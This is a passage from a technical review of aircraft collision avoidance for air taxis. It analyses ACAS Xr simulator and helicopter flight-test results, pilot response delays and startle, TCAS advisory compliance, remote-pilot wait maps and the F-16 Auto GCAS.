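A pilot ten times slower than the average would still have stayed just outside the horizontal limit of an NMAC (152 metres). Encounters like these cannot show how much a pilot's surprise reduces safety, because almost any delay would be safe. UAM-CAS leaves much less time to respond, since with its 2025 distances a five-second response ends in a collision.

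The experiment also compared only how the pilot and the autopilot carried out a manoeuvre, because ACAS Xr chose it in both conditions. Smith and colleagues did not test whether a pilot can choose a better manoeuvre after the first has failed, as UAM-CAS requires.

### The same system in real helicopters

Four months after Smith and colleagues presented their study, NASA flew ACAS Xr with automatic RAs and pilot override in the Connecticut tests. Rorie and Smith (2024), in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, report on 33 planned encounters, one of which the team had to drop. Two NASA test pilots took turns in the ownship. They could cancel an automatic RA with a button or by moving the controls, but never did.

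The pilots had reasons to take over. In one crossing encounter the system turned the helicopter through 122 degrees, for a while in the same direction as the intruder. In two others it ordered a climb, then a level-off before the pilots thought there was enough separation, then another climb. The pilots judged all three manoeuvres unacceptable but let them continue. Rorie and Smith suggest that the situation may never have become dangerous enough to justify stepping in. They add that the pilots could see the other helicopter and knew they were in a formal test. The flights also stayed above 1,500 feet, which removed the most common reason for refusing an RA in the simulator.

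Two other encounters show more about monitoring. In the first, the software that passed ACAS Xr's commands to the flight computer failed to stop a turn that ACAS Xr had cancelled. The pilot noticed at once and reported the fault by radio, and the engineers quickly found a fix. In the second, the intruder was descending head-on toward the ownship. ACAS Xr commanded a descent, which the pilot followed, and then a level-off while the intruder was still descending to the ownship's height. The test conductor, not the pilot, called off the encounter. The pilot might have acted a moment later, but up to that point had followed the guidance into a worsening position.

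The test pilots' response times varied more than those in the simulator. With the standard setting for a pilot on board, they began a manual RA in cruise after two seconds in both encounters that tested this. With the settings for airport areas and dense traffic, which issue the RA later, they took six or seven seconds at cruise speed. They took eight seconds to respond to a DAA alert in cruise, about twice as long as the simulator pilots, and were slower still near the hover. Each average comes from one to seven encounters, but most exceed the five seconds that ACAS Xr allows for an RA.

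Everyone on the flights knew what to expect. Button describes index cards that the test pilot carried, one for each encounter, with a map of the flight paths and a note on whether the pilot or the automation would fly the manoeuvre. The scripted paths would have kept the helicopters at least 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) apart, with some vertical separation as well, even if neither had manoeuvred. The pilots warned Rorie and Smith that real operations would probably go worse than the test, and that with the later resolution advisories a slightly slow or wrong first response could greatly reduce separation.

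### What surprise does to a pilot

Experiments outside collision avoidance suggest that pilots perform worse when surprised. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (2023) describes a study in which Casner and colleagues tested 18 pilots on an aerodynamic stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. When the event surprised them, pilots responded later and carried out the correct procedure less well.

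Surprise is a reaction to an event that does not fit what the pilot expected, while startle is the bodily jolt that follows something sudden and threatening. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to measure the effects of the two separately. They had 26 professional pilots fly a light twin-engined aeroplane alone in a moving simulator at Delft. The eight scenarios included an engine failure, a lightning strike and a heavy piece of cargo breaking loose. While flying, the pilots listened to a series of numbers and pressed a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones.

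Pilots responded 49 milliseconds more slowly for each additional point of startle they reported on a five-point scale. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. Pilots slowed most when they also had to correct the aircraft by hand. After adjusting for startle and surprise, Chen and colleagues found that pilots responded 257 milliseconds more slowly after the engine failure than on a normal take-off.

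A quarter of a second is small compared with a five-second allowance, but sorting numbers is much simpler than choosing an escape route. The duration of the slowing is probably more relevant. When pilots had to fly by hand, they stayed slower for all 28 seconds of the measurement, about as long as an ACAS Xr pilot has between the RA and the closest point of approach (CPA). They recovered quickly after a lightning strike or a blank display, which needed no correction. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so Chen and colleagues could not isolate the effect of manual control. They think real emergencies startle pilots more than their simulator did.

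A pilot taking over in UAM-CAS would get a sudden alert and have to fly by hand immediately. In the Delft experiment, pilots with more flying hours slowed less, which is a problem for an industry that will have to train many new pilots.

### Advisories in airline service

Airline crews do receive resolution advisories (RAs) without notice. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to examine responses to 1,176 initial RAs. Eight seconds after the RA, pilots had followed it correctly in only 38% of the assessable cases, and in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the one instructed.

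These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A pilot who meets the international standard takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach the required rate of climb or descent, and so can narrowly fail a check at eight seconds. Most of the "opposite" responses were to orders to level off. Many of those aircraft were probably still finishing their earlier climb or descent, since by 12 seconds the share of opposite responses had halved to 17% and the share of correct ones had risen to 55%. The radar also updated only every four seconds.

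Compliance with orders to climb or descend did not improve in the same way. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots correctly followed no more than a third of these orders, by every method and at every time they checked. The simulator pilots refused about one RA in 15, but Smith and colleagues counted only deliberate refusals, while the radar study also counted late or weak responses.

The radar could not show why pilots responded as they did. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, in which pilots did not follow 15% of RAs. The main reason, in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. The NASA simulator never showed the intruder outside the window, so its pilots could not have had this reason. A pilot taking over from UAM-CAS may well look for the bird or drone first, and may trust a glimpse of it over the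 display.

Airbus offers airlines an autopilot function that helps crews follow RAs, and presents it as one remedy for poor compliance. EUROCONTROL and IATA recommend regular simulator training with realistic scenarios that the crew does not know about in advance, which they say makes pilots less likely to disregard an RA.

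## Earlier warnings, hovering and landing approach

In the NASA study that compared manual and automatic avoidance, the air taxi was always cruising, and the resolution advisory (RA) came early enough to allow for a slow pilot response. An air taxi also hovers and lands, when it has less speed and height to spare. Rorie and colleagues tested ACAS Xr in all three phases in a second simulator study. They also tested whether an earlier warning helps a pilot who flies every manoeuvre by hand.

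### Six pilots, 360 encounters

Six helicopter pilots, averaging about 4,500 helicopter flight hours, each flew 60 encounters over two days in a full-motion simulator. The aircraft was again a lift-plus-cruise eVTOL design, but this time pilots could see the ground, buildings and the intruder through the windows. The intruder followed a recorded path and did not react. There was no other traffic and no controller, and ACAS Xr received perfect position data.

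A third of the encounters began in cruise at 110 knots, a third near the hover at 10 knots, and a third on a landing approach at 70 knots. The cruise and hover encounters started between 500 and 1,500 feet above sea level. Each pilot flew half of each group with one of the two ACAS Xr configurations and half with the other:

- With the collision avoidance configuration ("RAs only" below), pilots manoeuvred when the RA came, about 60 seconds before the closest point of approach (CPA).
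- With the detect and avoid (DAA) configuration ("early guidance"), an alert came about 100 seconds before the CPA, and pilots chose their own manoeuvre. An RA followed only if the conflict persisted.

The table gives the results for cruise and hover.

| | Cruise, RAs only | Cruise, early guidance | Hover, RAs only | Hover, early guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters that reached an RA | 100% | 32% | 100% | 60% |
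| Lost well clear | 25% | 6% | 67% | 38% |
| Severe loss of well clear | 3% | 6% | 25% | 13% |
| Response to a "turn" RA (s) | 1.83 | 1.13 | 4.06 | 3.13 |
| Response to a vertical RA (s) | 2.85 | 1.23 | 6.07 | 2.75 |
| RAs that pilots did not fully follow | 18% | 11% | 13% | 46% |
| Near midair collisions (NMACs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published percentages probably understate the benefit of early guidance. NASA's *Hazard Perception & Avoidance (HPA) Assured Vehicle Automation 1 Sim* (2023), a results briefing on the same study, gives raw counts. With early guidance, pilots lost well clear in 1 of 60 cruise encounters (about 2%) and 12 of 60 hover encounters (20%). With RAs only, the counts were 15 and 40, which match the paper's 25% and 67%.

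Rorie and colleagues probably calculated the published loss rates by dividing by the number of encounters that reached an RA. With RAs only, every encounter reached one, but with early guidance only 19 did in cruise and about 35 in hover. One loss in 19 is 5% and 12 in 35 is 34%, close to the published 6% and 38%.

### What 40 extra seconds buy

Pilots took longer to respond to early guidance than to an RA, because they had to choose a manoeuvre themselves. In cruise they took 5.24 seconds on average, three or four seconds longer than for most RAs. But the alert came 40 seconds sooner, so the slower response used only about a tenth of the extra time. In two-thirds of the cruise encounters, they resolved the conflict before an RA was due.

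Early manoeuvres can also be smaller. In the Connecticut flight tests, Rorie and Smith measured an average turn of 29 degrees in cruise with early guidance, against 80 degrees with RAs. The average height change was 104 feet, against 304 feet with RAs. A smaller manoeuvre uses less energy and leaves the aircraft closer to its route, so the pilot has less reason to hurry back.

RAs alone also worked fairly well in the simulator's cruise encounters, where pilots kept well clear three-quarters of the time. This result fits an RA issued 60 seconds before the CPA better than the 30 seconds used in the earlier comparison with UAM-CAS, because at 30 seconds pilots would usually have already lost well clear. If the RAs did come at 60 seconds, the gap between the two systems is wider than that comparison showed.

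Six pilots are too few to settle the smaller differences. Rorie and colleagues ran 12 significance tests, and five gave a p-value below 0.05. After a standard correction for multiple tests, only the difference in refused RAs in the hover would remain significant. The effect on well clear is still believable, because the gap in the raw counts is large and Rorie and colleagues expected its direction from the system's design. The faster response to vertical RAs with early guidance (p = 0.047) is much less certain, though it makes sense that a pilot who is already manoeuvring responds sooner.

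The absence of NMACs is also weak evidence. Zero in 60 encounters is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

Pilots on the ground would probably gain less from early guidance. In earlier studies, remote pilots flying with ACAS Xu took about 10 seconds longer to respond to a DAA alert. They used a mouse and keyboard and had to ask air traffic control for permission first.

### Leaving the hover

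In the hover, pilots with RAs only lost well clear in two encounters out of three. They took 6.07 seconds on average to respond to a vertical RA, although ACAS Xr assumes a response within five. (The paper's abstract puts all RA responses under five seconds, which its own results contradict.)

Part of the delay came from the controls. In cruise, moving the right-hand stick disconnected the autopilot and began the manoeuvre in one action. In the hover, pilots first had to press a thumb button to switch off hover mode. They then accelerated to at least 25 knots with the left stick, as instructed, while turning or climbing with the right.

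The extra second of response time does little harm by itself. At the simulator's climb rate of 1,000 feet per minute, it reduces the height gained by 17 feet. Gathering speed took much longer, with pilots needing 17 seconds on average to leave hover mode and reach 25 knots, according to the briefing. Rorie and colleagues conclude that ACAS Xr did not properly account for that time.

Even at 25 knots, an aircraft takes a long time to move sideways out of the way. By a simple calculation, not from the study, moving 4,000 feet sideways, the horizontal limit of well clear, takes about 22 seconds at 110 knots and about 95 seconds at 25 knots. Climbing or descending 450 feet, the vertical limit, takes 27 seconds at either speed. The practical way out for a hovering aircraft is therefore to climb or descend, and in 80% of the hover encounters with RAs only, ACAS Xr issued only vertical commands.

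The aircraft also became harder to fly just as the pilot needed it to move. Rotors support a lift-plus-cruise aircraft below 20 knots, and the wing gradually takes over as it speeds up, so its handling changes from that of a helicopter to that of an aeroplane. In Smith and Rorie's separate paper on the pilots' opinions, all six pilots said that habits from their own aircraft might have affected how they used the controls. They noticed this most while leaving the hover.

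The thumb button is specific to NASA's control scheme, and a manufacturer could remove it, but the flight tests suggest that some delay would remain. In a real helicopter at 20 knots, test pilots took almost seven seconds to begin an RA manoeuvre and seven to begin accelerating, compared with two seconds for an RA in cruise. They were flying the aircraft into position by hand and talking to the other crew by radio. The spoken RA also included no instruction to speed up, and both pilots asked for one, such as "Accelerate and turn right".

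Early guidance did not prevent every mistake at low speed. One test pilot was so busy that he missed the DAA alert and waited for the RA. Another climbed by mistake into the path of an overtaking intruder before correcting to a descent. That was the only loss of well clear in the low-speed flights with early guidance.

These delays matter for UAM-CAS, whose pilot may also take over in a hover. With the 2025 distances, a bird flying at 20 metres per second is then 114 metres away. The average pilot in this study took 6.07 seconds to begin climbing. The bird would cover 121 metres in that time, so it would reach the aircraft before the climb began.

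The comparison between hover and cruise is less reliable than the comparison between the two configurations. Rorie and colleagues designed a different set of ten encounters for each phase, so some of the difference between phases may come from one set being harder. Within each phase, pilots faced the same encounters with both configurations.

### Between the intruder and the ground

A hovering aircraft at air taxi heights may have little room to escape downward. The collision avoidance configuration ends a descent sooner than the DAA configuration because it has a fixed 750-foot cut-off, while the DAA logic protects only a small height above the ground.

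Suppose an aircraft hovers 1,000 feet above flat ground with an intruder approaching slightly above it. With the fixed cut-off, the pilot can descend on command for 15 seconds at 1,000 feet per minute, which adds 250 feet of separation. That is enough to avoid an NMAC but may not be enough to stay well clear. If the system treated the ground as an intruder instead, the descent could continue and add more separation.

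With early guidance, pilots did not fully follow 46% of the RAs in the hover, against 13% with RAs only. (The abstract gives 40%, which ASSURE repeated.) Rorie and colleagues attribute all the refusals with early guidance to proximity to the ground, because pilots levelled off or climbed while the guidance was still to descend. The briefing counts 15 refusals in 35 encounters, including nine in which the pilot levelled off early and four in which the pilot climbed.

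The 46% comes from a harder set of encounters than the 13%. Early guidance had already resolved two-fifths of the hover encounters, probably the easier ones, so the remaining RAs went to pilots whose first manoeuvre had not worked. The difference is still too large for this to explain all of it, and no pilot who received only RAs broke off a descent in the hover because of the ground.

None of these refusals led to an NMAC, so the study gives no reason to think the pilots were wrong. They could see terrain and buildings, and following the system's guidance might have brought the aircraft uncomfortably close to them.

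A fixed cut-off removes most of the disagreement but also removes an escape route. Some disagreement remains, because three pilots using that configuration in cruise also changed their response when they felt too close to the ground. Neither configuration helps much when there is no room to climb or descend. With each one, a pilot lost well clear in four hover encounters while stuck between an intruder above and the ground or an obstacle below. There, ACAS Xr tended to rule out both a climb and a descent and instruct the pilot to level off, often without offering a turn. Pilots often ignored that instruction and climbed or descended.

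Rorie and colleagues recommended adjusting the ground logic to what pilots find comfortable, and NASA said in a briefing that the next version of ACAS Xr would have a larger buffer above terrain and obstacles. The flight tests used that version but stayed above 1,500 feet, so they did not show whether pilots would accept the larger buffer.

Most of the pilots told Smith and Rorie that 1,000 feet per minute was too fast for climbs and descents and suggested 500, the rate that NASA's software used in the flight tests. The more comfortable rate delays separation, because a 450-foot change of height takes 54 seconds instead of 27.

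UAM-CAS would often put its pilot in this position. In the 2023 simulation, after the automated response to a head-on bird, the aircraft hovers at 800 feet, only 50 feet above the height at which ACAS Xr's fixed cut-off would rule out further descent. The scripted pilot turns right, which is the slowest way out of a hover.

### On approach

On the landing approach, pilots flew a 6-degree descent toward a simulated vertiport. The collision avoidance configuration had resolution advisories (RAs) switched off and gave pilots only traffic advisories. The detect-and-avoid (DAA) configuration gave them only vertical RAs and no early guidance.

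| | Traffic advisories only | Vertical RAs only |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time (s) | 22.88 | 2.64 |
| Lost the smaller well clear volume used near airports | 30% | 22% |
| NMACs, of 60 encounters | 2 | 2 |

NMACs occurred in both configurations, for different reasons. With traffic advisories only, the two pilots waited until they could see the intruder before they manoeuvred. With vertical RAs, the two pilots followed ACAS Xr's instruction to level off. Levelling off helps if the intruder is going to pass below, but some intruders were at the same height, and the instruction kept the two aircraft there.

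Two NMACs in 60 encounters are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to more than 11%, so the tie does not show that the two configurations are equally safe. The causes are more informative than the count, because a bad instruction is easier to fix than a pilot's 23-second delay in acting. According to NASA's briefing, the next version would no longer tell pilots to level off for traffic near an airport. In the flight tests with that version, ACAS Xr issued no "level off" RAs during simulated approaches.

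During those 23 seconds, an aircraft descending at 6 degrees and 70 knots loses about 280 feet and flies more than 800 metres closer to the landing site. Individual times also varied widely around the average. If the standard error of 7.07 seconds is across the six pilots, a typical pilot's average differed from the group's by about 17 seconds. In six encounters, all involving the same two pilots, the pilot did nothing.

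A real traffic advisory would leave pilots even less time. The software could not yet produce one, so Rorie and colleagues used the DAA alert instead, which came about 15 seconds earlier. On the other hand, the simulator's screens were less sharp than a real view, so pilots who wanted to see the intruder first let it come closer than they would have in flight.

The pilots agreed that seeing traffic through the window affected how they responded to ACAS Xr (4.0 on a five-point scale), and some ignored its guidance in favour of what they saw.

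The Washington collision, in which the airliner was too low to receive an RA, shows the harm that switching off RAs near the ground can do. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Airplane Systems Presentation* (2026) reports that a developmental ACAS Xr on a simulated helicopter cut the risk of an NMAC by more than half, without any change to the airliner's limits. That is a large reduction, but a considerable share of the risk remains.

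Lower limits would protect more of the approach, and all 12 airline and business-jet pilots whom Rorie and Sadler consulted wanted them. Seven of the 11 who suggested a height for approaches chose 500 feet. The pilots also warned that, under the present design, crews can think the danger is over when an RA disappears because the aircraft has descended past the limit, since they learn not to manoeuvre for a traffic advisory.

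The pilots' main worry about lower limits was that false alarms would distract from the landing and reduce trust. The exercise did not test this, since every scenario involved a real threat. It also presented the proposal as a response to the Washington crash, which probably made the pilots more favourable to it.

### What the pilots preferred

The six simulator pilots gave each of the two ACAS Xr configurations an average acceptability rating of 4.35 out of 5. Smith and Rorie also asked them whether the level of alerting was sufficient in each phase and which alerts they would choose for that phase.

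| Phase | Rating, RAs only | Rating, early guidance | Alerts the pilots would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 4.67 | 4.33 | Five of six: early guidance, then RAs |
| Hover | 3.83 | 4.00 | Three: traffic advisories and RAs; three: RAs alone |
| Approach | 4.17 | 3.67 | No majority; nobody chose traffic advisories alone |

For the approach, the column labelled "RAs only" refers to traffic advisories alone, because pilots had switched the resolution advisories (RAs) off. They rated this arrangement higher than the one with RAs, but none of them chose it when they could pick any combination. With six pilots, one or two people could account for a half-point gap in the ratings.

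In the hover, early guidance cut losses of well clear from 40 to 12, but none of the six pilots chose it for that phase. Some disliked the extra clutter on the display, and pilots in the hover already had to press a button, gain speed and watch the ground. The test pilots in Connecticut came to favour early guidance only when they used it in the air, where they could check a manoeuvre against the display before making it.

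## When the automation acts because the pilot has not

Automation has been flown far more as the pilot's backup than in the UAM-CAS order, because US fighters have carried a backup system of this kind since 2014. The hard part of designing one is deciding how long the automation should wait. Acting early takes control from pilots who were about to act, while waiting lets the intruder come closer and requires a sharper manoeuvre.

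### Waiting for a remote pilot

Pilots on the ground are likely to act late, because the aircraft must send them traffic information and their commands must travel back. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, simulated a drone that could follow a remote pilot's commands or avoid traffic by itself, with a round-trip delay of up to 10 seconds. In the baseline version, the onboard system took control whenever the drone needed a command and none had arrived, even if the pilot had already sent one.

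They replaced that rule with a table, the "wait map", which lists how many seconds the drone can afford to wait for each position and speed of the intruder. To calculate it, they divided an encounter into one-second steps. At each step, the drone either makes an evasive manoeuvre, which scores zero, or holds its course for another second, which scores

$$1 - \min\left(\frac{1220}{m}, \frac{122}{h}\right)$$

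Here $m$ is the predicted horizontal distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) and $h$ is the difference in height, both in metres. Waiting scores above zero as long as $m$ is above 1,220 or $h$ is above 122. If the intruder is predicted to pass 610 metres away with a height difference of 61 metres, another second of waiting scores −1, and manoeuvring is the better choice for the drone.

In this calculation, the intruder may every second turn by up to 5 degrees, change speed or change its rate of climb, each with a fixed probability. Tabassum and Bai traced the paths that end in a loss of well clear and averaged the time they take. For most positions the average is between 5 and 10 seconds, and it is shorter for an intruder coming head-on than for one overtaking from behind.

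In flight, the drone keeps waiting for the pilot only if the map allows at least 4 seconds and a separate forecast shows no loss of well clear within a set time. In most direct approaches, the forecast probably ends the wait before the intruder reaches the area the map covers. The map extends only 1,500 metres in each direction, but an intruder flying straight at the drone at 70 metres per second, the slowest speed simulated, breaks the 35-second limit for well clear at about 4.7 kilometres. The map is more useful for intruders that would have passed at a safe distance but may still turn towards the drone.

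When a late command arrives, the drone flies it if it is still safe. If it is no longer safe, the software keeps as much of the pilot's intention as it can:

1. It looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same plane and direction. If the pilot asked for a left turn, this could be a sharper left turn.
2. If there is none, it looks for one in the same plane, such as a right turn.
3. If that fails too, it takes any safe manoeuvre.

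On average, 84% of these blended commands matched both the plane and direction of the manoeuvre the pilot had commanded, and the other 16% matched only the plane. Few commands were blended, since about 93% were still safe when they arrived. But a pilot who asks for a left turn and gets a right one learns of the change only after the link delay, and may respond by correcting it.

Tabassum and Bai ran 10,000 encounters with each version. The table compares the two versions in which the delay varied at random around 5 seconds. The last row is calculated from their published rates.

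| | No waiting | Wait map |
|---|---|---|
| Times the onboard system took control because no command had arrived | 87,153 | 10,278 |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 |
| Pilot commands overruled | 7,564 | 0 |
| Near midair collisions (NMACs) | 0 | 0 |
| Total time without well clear, all encounters (s) | about 380 | about 450 |

Waiting let the intruder come closer. A drone flying at 55 metres per second toward an intruder at 100 metres per second loses 775 metres of separation in five seconds. Fewer encounters lost well clear with the wait map than without it, but the total time spent in that state was about a fifth longer. The losses were shallow, with the worst in any version scoring 3.79 on a severity scale where 10 marks a significant loss.

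Tabassum and Bai class the risk as "remote" on an FAA scale, but this label has little meaning because they divided the share of time in which well clear was lost by the number of hours simulated. Running twice as many encounters would have halved the result. When the delay was always 5 seconds, a simple rule that the drone always waits 5 seconds did about as well as the map, with the onboard system taking control 10,229 times. The map is worth its complexity mainly when the length of the delay is unknown.

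The simulated pilot was a computer model that chose its manoeuvres with the help of NASA's avoidance software, DAIDALUS. The results therefore show that a drone can wait for its pilot with a small reduction in separation, but they do not show that a human pilot's choice would have justified the wait.

### Guidance that lasts as long as the delay

The radio link may be the smaller part of a remote pilot's delay. In tests of an early version of ACAS Xu, pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to guidance on staying well clear, including the time to talk to air traffic control (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026, *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*). ACAS Xu recalculates its guidance every second and shows it as bands of headings to avoid, so the bands may well have moved by the time a slow pilot acts.

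Stroeve and colleagues compared the bands with a system that proposes a complete new route, which stays the same as long as both aircraft keep to it. They showed nine professional remote pilots videos of two drones on crossing paths. With the bands, the simulated drone turned away from the intruder, turned back when the bands receded, and repeated this several times. In one encounter it never got past the intruder and ended up flying alongside it. With the proposed route, it turned about a minute earlier and passed 1.3 nautical miles behind the intruder.

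Eight of the nine pilots preferred the route, and the ninth had no preference. As a group they also rated it as more competent and less risky. They probably disliked the bands partly because the simulated pilot always turned to the nearest permitted heading. Several said they would have turned the other way and passed behind the intruder, which a person using the bands could have done. The participants also only watched, and the research centre that employs Stroeve developed the route system.

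Route guidance depends on the two aircraft sharing their planned routes, so it cannot help with a bird or a drone that is not transmitting. A pilot who takes 17 seconds to respond is too slow to make the last manoeuvre to avoid them. At a closing speed of 98 metres per second, an intruder covers almost 1.7 kilometres in that time, more than the takeover distance in the 2022 version of UAM-CAS.

### Fighters: waiting until the last moment

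Fighter pilots often dive toward the ground on purpose, so automation that pulled them up early would ruin their attacks. But flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, though the pilot can override it.

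A warning alone would not be enough, because some pilots who fail to act are unconscious. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain, and Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, cite research in which the resulting incapacity lasted 28 seconds.

Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters, lists three requirements for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because an aircraft that manoeuvres without good reason is dangerous, and because pilots will override a system they do not trust.

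The system acts extremely late to avoid interfering with the pilot. Air Force Magazine describes a case in which it pulled a pilot out of a steep gun attack on a ground target a split second before the aircraft would have crashed. A pilot in control of the dive should already have pulled up by then.

A simplified calculation, not from these sources, shows why automation can wait longer than a warning system. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. Levelling out at 5 g takes about 140 metres, so the pull-up must begin about 1.4 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. If the pilot needs two seconds to respond to a warning, it has to sound at 340 metres. A pilot attacking a ground target may still be flying as planned at that height, and would learn to ignore the alarm.

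Engineers call an unnecessary activation a "nuisance". Altunkaya and Özkol define a nuisance-free recovery as timely and aggressive, meaning that the aircraft descends to a set safety margin above the ground but no lower, with at least one control at its permitted maximum. A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, and the pilot might regard it as unnecessary. Their design omits the usual flight-path prediction and recovered the aircraft in 849 of 850 simulated dives.

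The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These counts leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, but they are stronger evidence than most counts of saves, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

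Unwanted activations have been rare. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep reports three in 1,000 flying hours in one squadron. Most early complaints involved strafing, in which the aircraft dives to fire its gun at a ground target. Pilots who flew the attack at the recommended speed and angle had no trouble, but those who came in slow and shallow, or very fast and steep, could trigger a recovery. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on avoiding nuisance activations and on recoveries that resembled what the pilots would have done themselves.

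Designers can widen a system's protection and reduce its potential for nuisance at the same time. After a 2010 test programme with more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, engineers adjusted the path predictions, the recoveries and the height margins. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that these changes did both. A more accurate path prediction lets the system wait longer and still recover in time.

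### Would a last-moment system suit an air taxi?

The same principle would give an air taxi pilot useful time to respond if the alert came early enough. In the earlier head-on example, the gap closes by 256 metres while a vectored-thrust air taxi turns one wingspan off its line. If the automation takes a second to start the turn, it has to act at about 350 metres. A pilot alerted at 1,363 metres, the 2022 takeover distance, would have about ten seconds to act before the automation does, twice the response time that ACAS Xr assumes. From the 2025 distance of 503 metres, the pilot would have only a second and a half, and the automation would fly almost every emergency manoeuvre.

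Avoiding a bird is harder than avoiding the ground for two reasons. An air taxi with passengers cannot pull 5 g, so it has to begin its manoeuvre earlier, when more of the encounters would have ended harmlessly without one. A bird may also turn during the manoeuvre, whereas the ground stays where the map shows it. A system that waits until 350 metres has no time to correct a wrong guess about the bird's path.

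The Air Force also has a version for avoiding other aircraft, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes combining it with the ground system. The saves counted above all come from the ground system, so they are not evidence of how well last-moment avoidance works against a moving object.

### Airliners: the autopilot flies the advisory

On some airliners, the autopilot can fly a resolution advisory (RA) without pilot action. The Airbus function mentioned earlier does this if the autopilot is already engaged when the RA sounds, and the crew can disconnect the autopilot. The argument for this is based on the many late and weak pilot responses in Michalski and Drozdowski's European radar study.

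A typical climb RA requires 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, so each second of delay reduces the height gained by the CPA by about 25 feet. The table is based on the assumption that the CPA is 25 seconds after the RA and that the aircraft takes about three seconds to build up its climb.

| Start of the manoeuvre | Height gained by the CPA (feet) |
|---|---|
| After 1 second (autopilot) | about 560 |
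| After 5 seconds (standard pilot response) | about 460 |
| After 12 seconds | about 290 |

The difference between a prompt autopilot and a pilot who meets the standard is 100 feet, which equals the vertical limit of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). A crew that takes 12 seconds loses almost half of the available height.

In simulations of airline encounters cited by Stroeve and colleagues, differences in pilot performance affected the outcome more than the difference between TCAS II and its successor, ACAS Xa. An airline might therefore gain more safety from having the autopilot fly the old system's advisories than from buying the new system and having pilots fly its advisories by hand.

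The autopilot would mainly correct late and weak responses. It would help less with deliberate refusals, because a crew that has spotted the other aircraft can still disconnect the autopilot. Radar tracks do not record whether the crew or the autopilot was flying, so the European data cannot show how much the autopilot helps in practice.

### NASA's helicopters

NASA's flights off Connecticut in October 2023 tested automatic RAs in an aircraft more like an air taxi. A Sikorsky S-76B helicopter was the ownship, and a Black Hawk flew toward it as the intruder. Each carried a NASA test pilot and a Sikorsky safety pilot who could take full control at any time. Only the S-76B had ACAS Xr, and the Black Hawk did not manoeuvre to avoid the other helicopter.

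*Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) reports that when ACAS Xr issued an RA, NASA's software turned it into a flight path within a second. The software limited turns to 3 degrees per second and climbs and descents to 500 feet per minute. Sikorsky's flight control software then checked the result. According to Button, it acted as a "safety wrapper" that blocked any command to fly into the sea or to exceed what the helicopter could do.

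The wrapper met the strictest software safety standard, so NASA could change its experimental software between flights without certifying it to the same level. A manufacturer could use the same arrangement in an air taxi, with complicated avoidance software on top and a simpler, thoroughly tested layer underneath. The wrapper protects against impossible commands and commands that would crash the aircraft, but it would not stop the aircraft from turning toward a second intruder.

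To protect the crews, the mission rules required them to break off if they could not see the other helicopter at 0.75 nautical miles, or if the distance was not increasing by the time it had shrunk to 0.25 nautical miles. These rules also limited the tests, which could not show what the automation would do in a very close encounter.

The helicopters never came within NMAC distance. Rorie and Smith give the average separation for each setting.

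| ACAS Xr setting, at cruise speed | Horizontal distance (nautical miles) | Vertical distance (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| RAs only | 0.5 | 438 |
| Early guidance, pilot flies by hand | 1.8 | 389 |
| Airport area, late RAs | 0.09 | 567 |
| Dense traffic, late RAs | 0.09 | 671 |

With late RAs, the helicopters passed almost directly above or below each other, about 550 feet (0.09 nautical miles) apart horizontally, so nearly all the separation was vertical. Passing this way would be much riskier with a bird or drone whose height the sensors measure badly.

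The pilots never overrode an automatic RA, but although 33 encounters were planned, the automation flew RAs in only about a dozen, with two pilots. Early guidance left the manoeuvre to the pilot, and the pilots flew the low-speed encounters by hand. With no overrides in 12 encounters, the true override rate could still be as high as about one in five.

Baccheschi and colleagues found that pilots rated their workload lowest when the helicopter flew the RA automatically, and that the ratings varied most when pilots had to fly the manoeuvre themselves. The samples were too small for a statistical test.

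Both helicopters sometimes pitched slowly up and down by 5 or 6 degrees, about once every five seconds. The software kept adjusting their speed to hold a precise timetable in the wind, and a helicopter changes speed by tilting its nose. In a few cases the crews found the motion objectionable and disconnected the automation. Avoidance does not need such exact timing, but an air taxi that has to reach a crowded landing site on schedule might need it.

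NASA also tested a system derived from the fighters' ground avoidance system on the S-76B, in a shallow descent toward the water and against an imaginary wall 3,000 feet high. The software continuously predicts several escape paths, such as a straight climb or a climbing turn, and acts when the last clear one is about to run into terrain. An air taxi would need something like this alongside its traffic avoidance, because pilots in the simulator studies most often refused an RA when they were close to the ground.

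### Asking the pilot first, and having no pilot to ask

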